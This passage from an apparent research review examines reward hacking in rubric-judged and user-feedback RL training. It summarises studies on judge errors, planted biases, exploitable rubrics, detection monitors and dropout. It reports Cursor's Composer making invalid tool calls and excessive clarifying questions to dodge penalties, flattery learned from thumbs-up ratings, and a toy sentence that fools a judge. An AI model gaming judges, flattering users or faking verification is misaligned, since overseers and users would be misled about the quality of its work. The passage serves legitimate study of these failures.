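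With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Larger policies had the same problem. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, so a rise does not prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. A judge that makes random mistakes will sometimes reject a criterion at one checkpoint and accept it at the next, even if the answer has not improved. Late in training, these mistakes could make up most of the new credit.

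Better evidence comes from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues used yet another model to score the policy's responses. Training with the weak judge raised the policy's score from 0.214 to 0.293 in 200 updates, but the score then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Random mistakes by the training judge would slow learning but would not explain why the policy got worse while its reward kept rising.

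The panel is also an imperfect standard. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members matched the experts about as well as the strong training judge did, while the weak judge did clearly worse. Some of the exploitation that remained under the strong judge may therefore be the panel's mistakes, even though all three members had to agree.

### Three ways to credit an unmet criterion

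In 53,447 cases across the four training runs, the judge gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. Language models described and sorted the causes, which fall into three types. The examples here are invented and use the date-parsing task.

| What the judge does | Share of cases | Criterion | What the note contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | Names the cause and gives a date that the old parser misread | The cause, but no date |
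| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | States that other date formats still work | Only that the tests pass |
| Accepts something related but less exact | 29.4% | Explains that the parser swapped day and month | That the parser had trouble with some formats |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of the mistakes for both judges, and the shares hardly changed during training. Better rubric wording can reduce the first type. If the designer splits the first criterion in the table into two, a note without a date can earn credit only for naming the cause.

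### When the rubric leaves something out

To study omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics.

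| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

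The answers also became nearly three times as long, much as web pages grew under static judges. As answers met more of the "include this" criteria, they made more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly rose. The model apparently added errors mainly by saying more. This explanation rests on a correlation, and the team did not test it by retraining the model with a more balanced rubric.

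The size of the effect is uncertain because the judges without rubrics were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. These instructions penalize the style that the training produced. The effect was much smaller on HealthBench questions. Where both methods had a clear winner, the judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model 57% of the time, compared with 82% on the original questions. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding mistakes, but its questions are also different, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

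Overall quality still falls less after training with a strong judge than with a weak one. In medicine, as rated by GPT-5.4 alone, it fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

These results concern single answers to medical and science questions, so the percentages should not be applied to agents. The three mistakes probably carry over, because they concern how a judge reads a criterion. A long trajectory may even make the second type more common. A judge could see that the agent ran a test and infer that it checked its repair, even though the test failed and the agent ignored the result. Omissions are also likely, because listing everything a software project should include is no easier than doing so for a medical answer. But a program can check parts of an agent's work directly, so a designer doesn't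 have to leave everything to the judge.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows an answer's true quality or all of a judge's preferences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The noise is random, while the bias favours certain features of an answer, such as length or a confident tone. Hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays level or falls.

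The team's environment, CHERRL, makes the bias visible by adding a known one. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. GRPO trains on the total. In the date-parsing task, notes A to D earned rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2 under the first rubric. If note B also contains self-praise and earns the bonus, its advantage rises from +0.33 to +1.18, and note A's falls from +0.33 to −0.06.

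Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench. They planted four biases, one at a time, in each dataset. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. They suggest that in the other two, the feature the bias favoured was so rare in the model's answers that training had little chance to reinforce it.

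The onset of hacking is the first update at which the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the favoured feature have both passed set thresholds. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a successful answer early in training contains the feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer. If 20% of the successful answers contain self-praise (odds of 0.25) and a third of the unsuccessful ones do (odds of 0.5), the ratio is 0.5.

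| Favoured feature | Dataset | Odds ratio in the first 60 updates | Onset (update) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| A set format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. Rewarding good answers then also reinforces the feature, so the bias affects more answers. There were only six runs, but the order in which the policy exploited features within each dataset fits this explanation, and that order was the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

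A late onset did not mean less harm. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with the bias towards self-praise lowered the score to 36.1. The model still improved slightly with the biases towards certain words (44.4) and blessing phrases (43.2).

The experiment shows that a judge's bias can cause hacking, because the bonus was the only planned difference between the runs. It provides less evidence about how often this happens in practice. The bonus was large, given that the team counted any answer with an unbiased score above 0.5 as a success, and real judges have many weaker biases at once. The "unbiased" judge is also a language model with its own biases.

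### Rubrics that reward an unsupported answer

A rubric can reward a claim that the evidence doesn't support. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 169 tasks, each of which supplies a small set of documents and demands a firm conclusion that they cannot support. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the documents report no prevention trials and give no such probability. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", as if the lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained the problem scored 36.

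The test has four stages:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the task and the documents. Its instructions don't mention that the task may be impossible.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest answer against the rubric.
4. Another call to Opus 5 checks the first answer against a certificate, a statement of what an honest answer may and may not claim.

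A rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. On the 150 tasks used for the main comparison, 8% of the rubrics by Opus 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini were exploited, with nine other models in between. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. None of the 45 rubrics based on the certificates was exploited, as expected, because the certificates also define a violation.

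The absolute exploitation rates depend heavily on which model checks for violations. Qin and colleagues changed only the checking model and kept the same 45 rubrics, the same answers designed to exploit them, and the same scores. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear which checker was most accurate.

Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the difficult tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, though only the drop for Sonnet 5 is unlikely to be due to chance. Whether a rubric is exploitable also depends partly on luck. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each difficult task, in 27 of the 45 cases some were exploitable and others were not. Averaging the reward over several rubrics would therefore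 reduce the effect of many of these flaws.

The study didn't train a policy. Its attacker can read the rubric, whereas a policy in training is normally affected only through its scores. The policy does, however, get many attempts to find a weakness. A rubric for the date-parsing task could have the same flaw if it required a definite repair even when asking was the right response.

### A stronger judge or an earlier stop

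Switching to a stronger judge had the largest measured effect on judge errors, but stronger judges are expensive. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per token, as a stronger reference. The reference was affordable for regular checks but not for judging every attempt.

Those checks show why stopping early can help. The team trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics and tested them on other questions every 20 updates. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the reference judge's medical score peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. This is over-optimization, in which further training against an imperfect reward makes the true result worse. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar rise and fall with learned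 reward models, which predict a score instead of checking a list of criteria.

The self-internalization gap is meant to find the peak without a second judge. The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its instructions. The method then computes how probable the same policy finds these answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

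The gap is normally negative. For example, averages of −0.9 and −0.6 give a gap of −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with the rubric. The answers written with the rubric are a useful target because they score well from the start. On the medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training with the weak judge raised the score without the rubric only to about 0.38.

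In all four runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 updates of the panel score's peak. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when the panel's score had peaked. For three model sizes trained on medicine with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. The benefit was small because the panel's score had not fallen far.

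The gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot be used to detect what the rubric leaves out. Under the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

Wang and colleagues instead had an AI agent search the training logs for signs of hacking. It could see the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. On the six runs with hacking, the best version of the agent estimated when the hacking began with an average error of 20 updates. Two simpler monitors, which examined each stage of training separately, found no hacking in three of the six. The agent succeeded by comparing early answers with late ones. However, each test contained only one strong bias.

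### Leaving out criteria at random

Rubric Dropout changes the reward at each training update by removing a random part of the rubric. It scores every attempt at the same question on the criteria that remain. This is meant to keep a shortcut from earning credit for the same criterion every time.

In the first rubric for the date-parsing task, leaving out the criterion about headings and a worked example makes A, B and C tie. Leaving out any other single criterion keeps C ahead. C would therefore still lead in four updates out of five if dropout removed one criterion each time. More generally, if dropout removes a share f of the criteria, then before GRPO divides by the standard deviation

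average advantage with dropout = (1 − f) × advantage with the full rubric

Dropout adds noise, most of all to attempts whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion, but it does not change which attempts the rubric favours on average. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts more than that of broad improvements, but they treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

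The table gives the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. Each cell lists the best score during training, followed by the average over updates 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% → 28.2% | 67.5% → 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% → 29.2% | 69.4% → 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% → 30.1% | 69.8% → 57.4% |

Dropout made little difference to peak scores but reduced the decline that followed. In science, though, stopping ordinary training at its peak would give a model that scores 67.5%, ten points above the average late in training with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is, and it can be combined with early stopping. Results for smaller models also favour dropout, though the best rate varied and each setting had only one run. Leaving out about 60% of the criteria was slightly worse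 than leaving out none.

Many rubrics contain several versions of the same requirement. If three criteria all reward clear organization and dropout removes each with probability 0.5, all three disappear in only one update out of eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together, which improved the late scores further. Neither form of dropout can add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

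### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding omissions in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that has a serious defect but should still earn full marks under the rubric. A judge confirms that it earns full marks, and another model confirms the defect. A repair model then revises the rubric, and the method accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses credit and a reviewing model approves. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

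Each revised criterion must check one requirement and state the facts needed to judge it. This should also reduce judge errors, especially cases where a judge treats a partly met requirement as fully met.

On pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, rubrics from RubricArmor gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The figure was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question and 74.0% for the best competing method. RubricArmor's figure fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual answer. A concrete bad answer seems to help because the other models can check whether the defect is real.

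The team then used rubrics for 2,000 user requests to train three small models. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but some of the gains were small. On a benchmark that corrects for answer length, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won 33.6% of its comparisons after training with RubricArmor, 30.2% with directly written rubrics and 28.9% before training. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 42.4%, 41.7% and 40.0%.

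These comparisons show that the repaired rubrics are better rewards overall, but they don't measure how much exploitation remains. The team calls its evidence on hacking indirect. The repairs also depend on the models recognizing defects, and C's note alone would give them no reason to revise the rubric.

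## Feedback from users

People who use an agent's work can notice defects that no rubric mentions, because they run it on their own data. Someone who imports old invoices with the parser from attempt C may eventually see a wrong date, even if the note was polished. Explicit feedback is an evaluation the user gives deliberately, such as a rating or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is user behaviour, such as undoing an edit, from which a developer infers an evaluation.

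| Signal | When it usually arrives | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Right after an answer, or at the end of a conversation | Few users rate anything |
| The user's next message | Minutes to hours later | Most replies contain no verdict |
| Keeping or undoing an edit | Minutes to hours later | Users may keep code they have not read |
| A purchase | At the end of a shopping session | The buyer may regret it |
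| Merging a pull request | Hours to weeks later | The user may have repaired the work first |
| Agent's code that survives in the merged version | At the merge | Bad code survives if nobody notices it |

### Scoring the four attempts

Suppose each of the four attempts goes to a different user. An attempt earns 1 for approval, −1 for a complaint and 0 for any other reaction. Each user tries the dates from the bug report, which are also the dates in the hidden tests.

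| Attempt | The user's reaction | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moves on to the next task | 0 | +0.58 |
| B | Complains that one date is still wrong | −1 | −1.73 |
| C | Moves on to the next task | 0 | +0.58 |
| D | Answers the question | 0 | +0.58 |

B is the second-best attempt, but it is the only one penalized because its flaw is visible. C ties with A because C's stored answers cover every date the user tries. A complaint about another date might not come until weeks later.

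The advantages in the table treat the four attempts as one GRPO group. But a user normally sees only one attempt, so nobody knows how the same person would have reacted to the other three. Any method that learns from users has to work around this.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of its customers. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. These reproduce the computer well, but the person who directs the agent is much harder to simulate. Cursor therefore also learns from real use, in a repeating cycle:

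1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. A data pipeline converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its own test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Each update therefore uses data from the model it changes, or from a nearly identical one. Older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The rewards are noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch of interactions.

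Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor is reporting on its own product and gives no starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error. For example, if the changes are relative and 70% of edits stayed before, 71.6% stayed afterwards. The first two measures also seem close to the signals Cursor trains on, so they are not an independent check on those signals.

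Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer exploited the reward, one of which involved invalid tool calls. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call, so those attempts never received a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks that it would probably fail. If honest attempts at a hard task usually end in a complaint, updates make the actions in those attempts less likely. No update discourages the invalid calls, so they become relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

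In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask for clarification instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. If a kept edit earned 1, an undone edit −1 and a question 0, asking would earn more on average whenever the user was less than 50% likely to keep the edit, even if the request was clear. Cursor does want the agent to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in its reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the function. In the example, D benefits from the same flaw, because its question earns more than B's nearly complete repair.

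Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, where it produces a higher score. Users who are trying to get something done are less forgiving. But Cursor caught the agent's excessive questions by monitoring how often it made edits, and a hack such as C, which neither bothers users nor shows up in such statistics, would be much harder to find.

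### Labels from half a million rounds

*The Verification Horizon* describes a method that learns from what users write. The users were senior software engineers at the company who relied on a coding assistant in their daily work. For each round, which consists of one user message and the assistant's complete response, a Qwen model reads the user's next message and labels the response as positive, neutral or negative. The model must cite the words that justify the label and choose neutral when the evidence is ambiguous. It separately records whether the user's evaluation was fair, since an engineer may complain about a response that followed the instructions.

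The dataset contains 535,737 labelled rounds from 125,528 conversations. After the opening rounds, which only describe the task, 76.6% of the labels are neutral, 20.0% are negative and 3.5% are positive. The engineers usually went straight to their next request when the assistant did well. Their complaints were more informative, and the labelling model sorted them by cause.

| Reason for the complaint | Share | Example |
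|---|---|---|
| Faulty execution | 56.6% | A height limit still has no effect |
| Misunderstanding | 21.1% | The assistant changed the wrong button |
| Omission | 8.9% | The page offers no way to delete a student |
| Unrequested changes | 6.3% | The assistant overwrote an old file |
| Inefficiency | 4.9% | An installation runs for half an hour without a response |
| Poor communication | 2.1% | The user cannot follow the analysis |

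In failed conversations, 60.8% of the rounds were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. The team takes this as a sign of consistency, but the same model labelled both the rounds and the outcomes. A sample labelled by people would be a better test of accuracy.

Because each response has only one reaction, the team used a form of KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from single approved or rejected examples instead of pairs. It treats the agent's response to one request as a span. For each span with a positive or negative label, training raises

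value = σ(±β(r − z))

Training raises the value σ(±β(r − z)), where the sign is plus for an approved span and minus for a rejected one. Here r is the logarithm of the ratio between the span's probability under the model in training and its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The running average of r over many spans is z, β sets the sensitivity, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Raising the value makes approved spans more probable and rejected ones less probable. With the team's β of 0.01, a rejected span has a value of 0.5 when r equals z, 0.73 when r is 100 below z, and 0.95 when r is 300 below z. Because the curve flattens, training has little further effect on a rejected span that has already become much less probable. On neutral responses, the model learns to imitate the text.

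The comparison model imitated all responses equally, whatever their labels. It solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while the model trained with span-level preferences solved 59.8%. On an internal set of software tasks, the scores were 14.8% and 28.1%. A simpler method, which weighted approved text at 1.2 and rejected text at 0.8 during imitation, gained only one point on SWE-bench Verified but nearly matched the preference method on an instruction-following test (67.0% and 67.4%).

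Discarding the rejected responses lowered the model's average score over three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 37.2%. A likely reason is that rejected responses, like attempt B, also contain useful steps.

The gain depends on the settings. The preference method averaged 47.8% on the same three benchmarks with its best β, but 43.8% when β was twice as large. The team reports the best setting and the best checkpoint, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it would on new tasks. The benchmark results show that engineers' complaints can help a model repair software, but finding out whether engineers complained less about the new model would require a live comparison.

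### When approval rewards flattery

Evidence from chat models gives more reason for caution. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement. The team trained separate models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a thumbs-up or react in other ways. These models can score several new responses to the same message, whereas a real user reacts only to the one response they were shown.

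The team nevertheless decided against using these predictors as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because it had found four biases:

- Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the predictor favours flattery.
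- Some kinds of conversation receive far more approval than others, so the predictor can rely on the kind of conversation instead of judging the response.
- The predictor gives too much weight to signs of satisfaction in earlier messages and too little to the quality of the latest response.

The bias against clarifying questions arose in Meta's chats because a question did not earn a thumbs-up. Cursor's Composer had the opposite bias, since asking a question let it avoid the penalty for a bad edit. An agent can therefore learn to ask too often or too rarely depending on how the developer treats missing feedback.

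The failure of version 12 also influenced the decision. Meta's main reward came from a model trained on annotators' preferences between responses. On messages from users, this reward model scored version 12's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for the successful versions. But in the live test, one measure of engagement hardly changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep this win rate below 65%, and uses the predictors of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help select responses for the model to imitate. Version 12 is evidence against optimizing any learned model of preferences too hard, rather than against user ratings specifically, but the listed biases make ratings a risky target.

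In a better-known failure, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update days later because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's view that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

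The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and in OpenAI's early assessment, improvements that looked good separately may have caused the problem together. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

Before the launch, some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but positive A/B test results persuaded OpenAI to release it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. A test that counts the same ratings as the training reward is likely to favor flattery for the same reason that training did.

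### Purchases

A purchase costs the user money, so it might seem to be a more serious verdict than a rating. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained an agent on 6,303 sessions from the Chinese online shop JD.com, all of which had ended in a purchase. The agent reads the conversation and the search results, and then ranks the products it recommends. If the product that the shopper bought is at position k among the first ten, the reward is

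reward = 1 / log₂(k + 1)

The reward is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. It is 0 if the product is missing and −1 if the response has the wrong format. Because the purchase is stored as the answer, a program can score any number of new attempts at an old conversation. The team used GRPO with five attempts per group.

The 8-billion-parameter model put the purchased product first in 26.8% of test sessions before training and 41.1% after. The share of lists with the product in the top ten rose from 61.0% to 85.7%. In a second stage, the team trained the agent on the shoppers' replies with a method much like Cursor's text hints. The hint was the shopper's next message and an explanation of what had gone wrong. After both stages, a judge considered the shopper's problem resolved in about 60% of test cases, up from about 55% before training.

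The purchase reward covers only sessions in which someone bought something, so the agent cannot learn from it when the best advice is not to buy. It also counts every product except the one bought as wrong, even one that would have suited the shopper better. The team tested the agent on past sessions, not with new customers, so the results show that it became better at predicting purchases but not that shoppers were happier with what they bought.

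An answer can satisfy a judge without solving the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper wants clothes that will arrive the same day, and the original agent lists sets that will arrive the next day. The trained agent recommends sets from two of the same brands and mentions 30-minute delivery. The judge marks the problem as resolved, though the example contains no evidence that these sets could arrive that day. A real shopper might find out whether they could only after ordering.

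### Code that survives

For programmers, the nearest equivalent of a purchase is keeping the agent's code. Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark-trained critics failed to predict real outcomes, also trained critics on conversations between programmers and the coding agent OpenHands. They divided each conversation into segments, each of which runs from a user's request until the agent declares it finished. Their preferred measure of success is code survival:

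survival = lines from the segment that remain in the merged version / lines that the segment added or changed

Suppose A, B and C each change 40 lines of code, and B's user rewrites four of them before merging. If the score is the share of changed lines that the user keeps, B scores 0.9 and A and C score 1. This is fairer to B than a score based on a complaint, but it does not reveal the problem with C. D has no score because it changed no code.

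Whether the project merged the pull request is a coarser measure than the survival score, because several conversations can contribute to one request, and the user may have undone some of the agent's changes or added corrections before the merge. Only 4% of the 151,837 segments had a survival score, and only 6% had a merge result.

To learn from the remaining segments, the team had a language model label up to 24 features in each one, such as skipped tests or a frustrated reply. They then trained the critic to predict these features as well as survival. Given one success and one failure from real use, the best critic ranked the success higher 69% of the time, compared with 65% for a critic trained on survival alone. The critic also helped choose between attempts at 148 SWE-bench tasks on which some attempts had passed and others had failed. The attempt it ranked highest out of eight passed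 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

The team then tested whether they could use these signals to select good training examples. They trained a coding model to imitate 3,673 segments, chosen in three ways.

| Segments used for training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Chosen at random | 46.2% |
| Highest scores from the critic | 47.8% |
| All of the agent's code survived | 50.4% |

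The model trained on the critic's selection solved only six more of the 500 tasks than the untrained model, a difference that could easily be chance. Selecting segments by actual code survival looks more useful, with a gain of 19 tasks. Part of that gain may come simply from training on segments that produced code, because every segment with a survival score did, while a random sample also includes segments in which the agent only discussed a problem. Training on segments whose code did not survive would show how much survival itself matters.

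### How faithful users are

*The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful verifiers because the agent is meant to fulfil their intent. Unlike the Pylint tests, a user would not reject a working repair because a helper function had an unexpected name. About a third of the engineers' complaints concerned misunderstandings, unrequested changes, inefficiency or poor communication, which final tests often miss.

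The paper also considers user feedback relatively robust because people judge an agent by its actual usefulness. That robustness depends on whether users discover the truth before they react. A crash or a missing button is obvious immediately, but GPT-4o's users had no comparable sign that a compliment was undeserved. The stored answers in C have practical consequences, but only after the user has moved on. Feedback from beginners would probably miss more errors than feedback from senior engineers, who can read the code and describe what is wrong with it.

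Users can also be satisfied with a product that does not benefit them. The best versions of Meta's chat model increased engagement by up to 19.4% on one measure, but people can spend more time with a product without being better off. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender system for the video app Kuaishou that adjusts its reward to account for the length of each video, since long videos collect more viewing time whatever their quality. This removes one bias, but the developers still count more time in the app as a success.

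Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied, and 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the others leave a rating. The developer receives 160 positive ratings and 200 negative ones, an approval rate of 44% when the true rate is 80%. Comparisons between versions of the agent could still be useful if this distortion were the same for every version, but training may change who responds. An agent that ends each task with warm thanks might get more ratings from satisfied users without doing better work.

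An agent can also influence users before they give feedback. C's polished note can persuade a user that the repair works and needs no further checking. This can happen without the agent planning it, because training makes confident notes more common if they attract fewer complaints. Users could also manipulate the agent, for example by organizing negative ratings of answers they dislike. If the agent were trained on new ratings quickly, the developer would have little time to notice.

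Experts could inspect a random sample of attempts, including those that drew no reaction. The developer could then estimate how many of the neutral attempts are like C.

### Privacy and consent

Learning from users also means putting their messages, code and purchases into a training system. Meta's data pipeline removes identifying information before annotation and training. Zhang and colleagues used anonymized shopping records. Removing names is less effective for code, which can reveal trade secrets without identifying anyone.

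Someone who asks an agent for help has not necessarily agreed to train it or to try out a new version every few hours. A developer can ask for permission and let people refuse, but refusals affect the training data. If companies with confidential code are more likely to refuse, the agent will learn less from the kind of work they do.

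## How much error a reward can carry

Tests, judges and users all sometimes reward bad work or reject good work, yet training on their judgments often improves a policy. How much harm these errors do depends less on how common they are than on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a verifier rewards a bad attempt with probability a and refuses a good one with probability b, whatever else is true of the attempt. Then

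expected reward of a bad attempt = a

expected reward of a good attempt = 1 − b

gap = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a bad attempt earns 0.1 on average and a good one 0.8. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier, so the update still favours good attempts, but more weakly. The gap disappears when a + b = 1, as it does if the verifier accepts attempts at random. If a + b exceeds 1, training favours bad attempts.

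GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the effect. In a large group where half the attempts are good, the average advantages of good and bad attempts shrink from ±1 to about ±0.70. If only 10% are good, the gap between the two averages falls from 3.33 to 1.86, or 56% of its former size. More than half of the rewarded attempts are then bad (9% of all attempts, against 8% that are good and rewarded), but good attempts still have a higher advantage on average. Training takes roughly three times as many attempts to get an equally clear signal in this case, compared with twice as many when half are good.

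The same arithmetic suggests that false positives do more damage on hard tasks and, by symmetry, that false negatives do more on easy ones. On a task where 10% of attempts are good and the gap is 0.3, the distance between the advantages is 0.62 if the false positive rate a is 0.6 and the false negative rate b is 0.1, but 0.89 if the two rates are swapped. This may explain why two studies disagree about which error is worse. Rad and colleagues, whom Gupta and Joshi cite, trained a model on programming problems. With a gap of 0.3, it scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Mitsuhashi and colleagues, whom Arunkumar V, Gandhudi and colleagues cite in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found false negatives more damaging on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That would fit if their models already solved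 most of the problems.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also review, reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning at a gap of 0.4. It gives the average direction of an update and does not guarantee that a particular training run stays stable.

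### Errors the policy can trigger

The derivation treats *a* as a constant. If the verifier's mistakes depend on something the policy can produce, *a* depends on the policy, and training raises it.

Suppose a judge accepts any note that contains the sentence "Verified against all supported formats". Agents that write the sentence skip the repair, so their attempts are always bad but still earn 1. Other attempts are good 60% of the time, and the judge makes random errors on them with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so they earn 0.52 on average. The table shows what happens as more attempts include the sentence.

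| Attempts with the sentence | Average reward | Good attempts | False positive rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.52 | 60% | 10% | 0.70 |
| 2% | 0.53 | 59% | 14% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 30% | 74% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 6% | 96% | −0.16 |

The judge follows the same rule in every row, but the sentence earns more reward than honest work, so each update makes it more common. This happens even though an audit before training would probably have found a false positive rate of 10% to 14% and a comfortable gap. If the judge accepted the sentence only half the time, it would earn 0.5, slightly less than an ordinary attempt, and training would not favour it.

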